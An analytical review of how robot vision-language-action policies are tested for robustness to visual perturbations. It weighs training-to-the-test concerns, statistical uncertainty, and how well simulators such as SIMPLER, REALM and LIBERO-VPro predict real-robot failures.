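Yu and colleagues ran 1,506 of the 10,030 tasks once each, drawing them at random from each suite. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 1.3 points, too small to explain a 15-point gap either. Variation between runs is even smaller, as FastWAM's score varied by only about half a point over the three runs in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. The remaining explanations are differences in the trained networks and in the test software. Yu and colleagues trained their own copy of FastWAM, while *IndustrialVLA-Bench* used released checkpoints where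 possible. The test software may also differ in how it prepares the images, how many actions the robot executes before the policy gets new images, and when an episode ends.

Differences in training data are a more basic problem. OFT-Plus was trained on the kinds of change that LIBERO-Plus tests and scored 79.5%. π0.5 scored about 85% without such training, if its LIBERO version was trained on the standard demonstrations, as is usual. *ΔWAM* reports training on "the official demonstrations", which could mean either LIBERO's standard set or the varied set from Fei and colleagues. A leaderboard that lists all three together compares a policy trained on the tested kinds of change with policies that may not have been.

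Comparisons within one paper are safer when only one thing changes. Yu and colleagues kept FastWAM's architecture, data and training budget fixed and changed only what it learned to predict. Success on their 1,506 tasks was 45.6% when it learned from actions alone, 55.3% when it also learned to generate future video, and 64.5% when it instead learned to predict a compressed form of future images. The policies had no extra practice with perturbations, so varied data isn't the only way to raise a robustness score. However, the 64.5% is the best result from five versions of the compressed-image target, the lowest of which scored 44.6%. Choosing a design by its test score makes that score somewhat too favourable, even when no test condition appears in the training data.

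### Broad training or practice for the test

One view is that these gains are what robot builders need, and that training should vary everything that may vary in use. A factory that knows its cameras will shift by up to 20 degrees can train for that, and doesn't need the resulting ability to be general. Some evidence also suggests that training on one fault helps with related ones. When Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 with a camera that sometimes went black, the policy also coped better with a frozen one.

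The opposing view is that once a list of perturbations is public, developers will optimize for it. They can generate training data with the same program that generates the test, as Fei and colleagues did, and the score then measures how well the training covered the list rather than how the policy would handle an unlisted fault. OFT-Plus fits this description well, since it gained 37 points on the benchmark's own cameras and none on a shifted wrist camera.

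These views agree that practice helps with the practised change. They differ on how much it helps with others, and an experiment could measure that by leaving one kind of change out of training. It would need three copies of the same policy with equal amounts of training. Copy A learns from ordinary demonstrations only, copy B from demonstrations with every kind of variation except the one under test, and copy C from demonstrations that include that one too. If $J_A$, $J_B$ and $J_C$ are their success rates under the left-out change, the share of the possible gain that comes from general improvement is

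$$T=\frac{J_B-J_A}{J_C-J_A}.$$

A value near 1 would support the idea that training on broad variation helps with unlisted faults, and a value near 0 would mean that the policy had learned to handle only the listed ones. For a shifted wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus approximate copies A and B, and the numerator is −0.7 points. Nobody has trained copy C, so the size of the possible gain is unknown, but both policies score about 73%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

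The left-out change should be one, such as a shifted camera, that the policy can handle with movements it already knows. If the change requires a new grasp, copy B may fail because it hasn't learned that grasp, even if it interprets the images well. The organisers would also have to keep the change secret until training and model selection are finished. They would need to repeat the experiment with several different changes, since practice with blur may well help with fog but not with a moved camera.

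## Whether simulated failures predict failures on real robots

Nearly all the success rates in these benchmarks come from simulated robots. A simulator may accurately predict some of the following for real robots but not others: how often a policy succeeds (absolute success), which of several policies succeeds most often (policy ranking), and which changes harm a given policy most (perturbation severity).

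Perturbation severity can come out right even when the other two are wrong. Suppose two policies learned from real camera images, and both lose some of their successes in simulation because the images look slightly unfamiliar. Policy A keeps half of its successes and policy B keeps 90%. Their success rates, in percent, might be:

| Policy | Nominal | New lighting | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
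| A, real robot | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| A, simulated | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| B, real robot | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| B, simulated | 63 | 54 | 27 |

Every simulated rate is too low, and B wrongly looks better than A. But the simulation correctly shows that moving the camera hurts both policies more than new lighting does. If $R_{p,c}$ is the real success rate of policy $p$ under condition $c$, the simulated rate in this example is

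$$S_{p,c}=a_p\,R_{p,c}.$$

The factor $a_p$ is the same in every condition, so it cancels when a tester compares two conditions for one policy, but not when they compare different policies. The argument fails if the simulator reproduces one condition less accurately than another, for instance by changing a lamp's colour realistically but not its shadows.

### SIMPLER, an early attempt

Li, Hsu and colleagues, a different group from the one that created ReViP, built SIMPLER to test policies trained on real robots (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They aimed to match the real scenes only closely enough for simulated and real results to agree.

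To match the control, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the hand followed its real path. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a drink can when it repeated a recorded grasp. To match the images, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto the objects and recoloured the arm. On drawer tasks, however, matching the background and the drawer but not the arm made the policy ranking worse than no matching.

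They measured agreement in two ways. Pearson's correlation, $r$, is 1 when simulated success rises in a straight line with real success. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order, then averages these differences over the $N$ policies:

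$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 75% and 20%. Swapping the first two in the simulated ranking gives an MMRV of 0.03, while swapping the last two gives 0.37.

Across six policies and three kinds of task on one robot, the matched simulation averaged an $r$ of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.06. Action error on recorded data was a much worse predictor, with an $r$ of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.38, which agrees with the other evidence against open-loop evaluation. However, the policies were fairly easy to rank because three of the six were versions of RT-1 from different stages of training, including one from the beginning. Simulated success rates were also less accurate than the correlation suggests, and on the drawer tasks they differed from real ones by an average of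 14 points even with everything matched.

Li and colleagues also tested whether simulation predicts how much different visual changes lower a policy's success. They used two versions of RT-1 and two examples each of new backgrounds, lighting, distractors, table textures and camera poses. Changes to camera pose and table texture lowered success the most, both in simulation and on the real robot, while lighting and distractors had little effect. The simulator also reproduced the difference between kinds of table texture. Plain colours lowered success by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while patterns lowered it by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation.

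In their most convincing test, Li and colleagues checked a prediction from simulation on a real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and another policy, RT-1-X, was less so. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive. The test was small, with only two policies and one kind of change, but the weakness showed up in simulation before anyone had looked for it on the real robot.

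The same example shows that a rendering flaw can look like a weakness in the policy. Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of simulated attempts with one of the recoloured arms and in none with the simulator's original arm.

### Comparing simulators by what hurts most

SIMPLER pastes in backgrounds that work only with fixed cameras, so it can't test policies that use a wrist camera. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) simulated both fixed and wrist views for DROID, a robot-arm setup that many laboratories share. They compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, covering three VLA policies, seven tasks and five visual or behavioural perturbations. If they divided the pairs evenly, each combination of policy, task and perturbation had only about six to eight.

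The reported correlations are strong overall and under each perturbation, with most points close to the line where real and simulated scores are equal. The scores give partial credit for stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting, so they are not success rates. Pooling easy and hard tasks can inflate the correlation, as in THE COLOSSEUM's real-robot check.

In the larger simulated part of the study, blur, contrast and lighting mattered least, and unfamiliar objects mattered most. Sedlacek and colleagues measured the typical size of each effect, ignoring its direction, and found at least 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every purely visual change. But each score comes from 25 rollouts. If scores for individual rollouts had a standard deviation of 0.35, two identical conditions could typically differ by about 0.10, so much of the apparent effect of the mildest changes may be noise.

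*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) measured policy ranking and perturbation severity separately. It ran five VLA policies on nine tasks in REALM, SIMPLER and VLA-Arena, and on a real DROID robot. The real robot completed 1,115 rollouts, five for each combination of policy, task and perturbation type. A policy's real success rate under one type of perturbation therefore comes from about 45 rollouts and has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

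To compare severity, the study rescales each policy's results. If $S_d$ is the success rate under perturbation type $d$, the sensitivity is

$$I_d=\frac{S_{\max}-S_d}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the policy's highest and lowest rates over all the types. The least harmful type gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. The table shows averages over the five policies, along with the rank correlation between the simulated and real orders of the policies.

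| Setting | Blur, contrast and light | Moved objects | Reworded instructions | Unseen objects | Policy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 | – |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – | 0.40 |

REALM ranked the four perturbation types in the correct order of severity, though its policy ranking was only moderately accurate. VLA-Arena wrongly ranked moved objects as the hardest perturbation. A simulator can therefore produce the wrong order of severity as well as the wrong policy ranking, and the simple model with a constant factor doesn't always hold.

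With only five policies, even the ranking correlations are weak evidence, because a random order would reach 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. The severity measure also ignores absolute size, so a simulator in which every change lowered performance by two points could match a real robot on which each change lowered it by fifty. The only visual changes the study tested were in blur, contrast and light. It didn't test missing, stale or contradictory camera images.

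Brief fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations improved agreement between simulated and real results. With ten demonstrations per task, REALM's ranking correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88, and its average error in severity fell from 0.11 to 0.04. With 20 demonstrations, simulated severity matched the real robot less well than it did without fine-tuning. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* suggests that the policies became too specialised in the simulated tasks and stopped reacting normally to changes such as reworded instructions. The researchers needed real-robot results to find the best amount of fine-tuning, so a tester without a real robot couldn't know when to stop.

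### Reconstructed scenes, shared robots and video models

Other projects make simulated scenes or real-robot evaluations more varied, but few check whether individual visual changes have the same effect in simulation as on real robots.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a video scan of two to five minutes into a simulated scene. It represents the scene's appearance with many small coloured disks, which allow realistic images from a moving wrist camera, and adds a solid surface model for the physics. The average correlation between simulated and real results is 0.83 or 0.9, depending on the version of the paper. This is good evidence that the method can compare policies in ordinary scenes, but it doesn't show whether moving the camera or changing the lighting does the same harm in the reconstruction as in the real scene.

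In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically reconstruct scenes from robot videos in simulation, then change the background, shift the colours or rearrange the objects. All six policies they tested did worse with new backgrounds and with rearranged objects. Their real-robot check used only three policies and one unaltered task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, and one failed in both. If each match were decided by a coin toss, all three would match one time in eight. Because the check included no altered scenes, it doesn't show whether the same changes would make the policies do worse on real robots.

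Jangir and colleagues also found that every policy they compared scored higher in SIMPLER's four scenes than in their own 70 scenes based on the same robot dataset. Testing in only four scenes may overstate how well a policy performs, even when simulated and real results agree in those scenes.

In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at different sites run pairs of policies on real robots and judge which did better. The tests cover a wide range of rooms and objects, but as Sedlacek and colleagues point out, they don't vary one factor at a time, and the setups can change. RoboArena is therefore a useful reference for ranking policies but not for measuring how severe a perturbation is. PolaRiS scores correlate with RoboArena's at 0.98.

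A video world model replaces the physics simulator with a network that generates the next camera images from the robot's actions. *RoboWorld* (2026) recreated RoboArena episodes for eight policies in such a model, with GPT-4o judging the results. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, and the comparison took 100 hours of computing on H100 chips. Agreement improved with more trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) ran policies on four tasks from the same 20 starting arrangements in its model and on a real robot. It also found strong correlations, but claimed only that the model shows which policy is better, not how often each one succeeds.

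Those 20 arrangements came from the range covered by the world model's training data. A perturbation test would deliberately go outside that range, and a model trained without upside-down bowls might generate an unrealistic grasp of one. Sedlacek and colleagues also note that world models offer little control over individual properties such as lighting or an object's mass. Jain and colleagues found that the openly available video models simulated physical interactions poorly. Blacking out or delaying a camera would be easier to simulate, because the tester could alter the generated images before they reach the policy.

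### LIBERO-VPro on a real arm

*LIBERO-VPro* tested image faults on real hardware. The researchers ran π0.5 and the world-action model LaWAM on a Franka Research 3 arm with a third-person camera and a wrist camera. One task was to pick up an object and place it, and the other was to move a white box from left to right. Each policy attempted each task ten times under five conditions, for a total of 200 rollouts:

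- **Normal:** both cameras work and the objects are in their usual places.
- **Missing camera:** a black frame replaces the third-person image.
- **Contradiction:** the target is hidden from the third-person view but visible to the wrist camera.
- **Distractor:** another object takes the target's usual place, and the target is nearby.
- **Delay:** the third-person image is one replanning cycle old, meaning that it comes from the previous time the policy chose its actions.

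The table shows successes out of ten.

| Task and policy | Normal | Missing camera | Contradiction | Distractor | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, π0.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick and place, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Move, π0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Move, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. This falls to 2.5% when $p$ is about 0.31, so no successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The same method gives these 95% confidence intervals for the other results:

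| Successes in ten | Compatible true rates (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–31 |
| 1 | 0–45 |
| 2 | 3–56 |
| 3 | 7–65 |
| 4 | 12–74 |
| 8 | 44–97 |
| 10 | 69–100 |

Even so, most of the losses are too large to be due to chance. With the missing camera, the contradiction or the distractor, the policies succeeded in 5 of 120 rollouts, compared with 36 of 40 under normal conditions. Even the least clear of these twelve drops, from ten successes to three, would occur less than 1% of the time if the condition made no difference.

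Under delay, π0.5 clearly did better on the moving task than on pick-and-place, with ten successes against two. LaWAM showed no such difference, with four against three, and its drop from eight successes to four on the moving task could easily be chance. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from repeated attempts at these two tasks, not the variation across other tasks, which was a large source of uncertainty in LIBERO-RIG.

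### How well the real arm matched the simulation

Combining the two tasks gives 20 real rollouts per policy and condition. The next table compares their success rates, in percent, with those from the closest simulated tests.

| Condition | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real | LaWAM, simulated | LaWAM, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person camera missing | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cameras disagree on whether an object exists | 57 | 15 | 61 | 0 |
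| Distractor in the usual place | 22 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Third-person camera stale | 21 | 60 | 10 | 35 |

The simulation did not predict absolute success rates. If π0.5's real success rate without the third-person camera had matched the simulated 43%, one success or fewer in 20 trials would have happened about once in 5,000 experiments. Part of this gap probably arises because the simulated figure averages several ways of replacing the missing image, while the real test used only a black frame. With a black image, Suh and colleagues' simulated π0.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time, which is closer to the real result.

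The order of severity didn't match either. For both policies, the contradiction was the mildest of the four conditions in simulation, but the delay was the mildest on the real arm. This may be because the simulated stale images include longer delays, freezes and replays, while the real test used a single short delay. The contradictions differ too, because the simulated test can falsify either camera's images. The real and simulated tests also used different tasks and probably separately trained networks, though the paper doesn't describe how the policies were prepared for the real arm.

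The paper's claim that these failures also occur on real robots holds for three of the conditions. Its claim that the effect of a delay depends on the task holds for π0.5 on these two tasks. The paper suggests that the moving task tolerates delay because it has fewer stages, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish that explanation.

Other interpretations are less certain. As in simulation, the unfamiliar black frame may itself have caused many of the missing-camera failures, which the paper takes as confirmation that policies depend strongly on having both views. The distractor failures fit a spatial prior, but the physical results include no count of what the gripper touched. In the one LaWAM failure that the paper illustrates, the arm missed the object, which a movement error could also explain.

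One real-robot result conflicts with the simulation, where both policies succeeded in 93% of rollouts with the target masked. On the real arm, there were 3 successes in 40 trials when the target was hidden from only the third-person camera. Many of the simulated masks were milder, but the real result does not support the idea that policies tolerate a hidden target.

The choice of conditions also made agreement easy. All four had lowered success considerably in simulation, so a simulator that predicted failure after any change would have matched the real results about as well. A better check would include changes that had little effect in simulation, such as masking the plate or adding a distractor that resembles the target. If the real policies failed under those changes too, testers would know that the simulator can't separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

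### The case for simulation and the case against it

Simulation makes large tests practical. Testing six policies on a real robot in all 96 of LIBERO-VPro's settings, with 100 rollouts per policy in each setting, would require 57,600 rollouts. At two minutes per rollout, including the reset, this would take one robot 1,920 hours, or 240 eight-hour days, and give standard errors of up to 5 percentage points. Using ten rollouts instead of 100 would reduce the time to 24 days, but the standard errors would be up to 16 points.

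A simulator can also repeat the same starting positions and faults exactly for every policy, which makes comparisons more precise. It can change one thing at a time, whereas on a real robot a new lamp may change the shadows and the camera's exposure along with the colour of the light. Faults in the image stream are an exception, because software can black out or delay a real camera's images as precisely as a simulated one's. Simulated results for these faults are therefore the easiest to check on real hardware.

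*X2Real* (2026) points out that real tests naturally include sensor noise, contact between objects, control delays and hardware quirks. A simulator includes these only if its designers add them. Rendering errors can also make a policy trained on real images look weaker than it is, as the arm colour did for Octo-Base. LIBERO avoids this problem by training and testing policies on the same kind of simulated images, but that leaves open whether policies trained on real images would have the same weaknesses. The agreement that Li and colleagues and Sedlacek and colleagues found between simulated and real tests doesn't answer this question, because they used policies trained on real data in both.

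Errors in a simulator's contact physics may matter less when comparing visual changes, since they affect every condition. In SIMPLER, varying friction and an object's mass changed success by up to 15%, but agreement with real results stayed high. However, those tasks involved mostly rigid objects and grasps that didn't need to be precise. Jangir and colleagues say that simulators still poorly model tasks that need precise contact, such as plugging in a charger. Contact physics also determines how far off-centre a grasp can be before the object slips, and therefore whether a small visual error becomes a failure.

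A more basic problem with the LIBERO-based tests is that their designers chose the delays, camera angles and mask sizes without measuring how often such faults occur on working robots. For a policy with eight-step chunks at 20 steps per second, a delay of one replanning cycle is 0.4 seconds, more than ten times the 30-millisecond camera delay measured on the real robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. Even with better rendering, to predict a policy's success rate in a particular factory or kitchen from simulation, a tester would need records of how often the cameras there fail, for how long, and at what point in the task.
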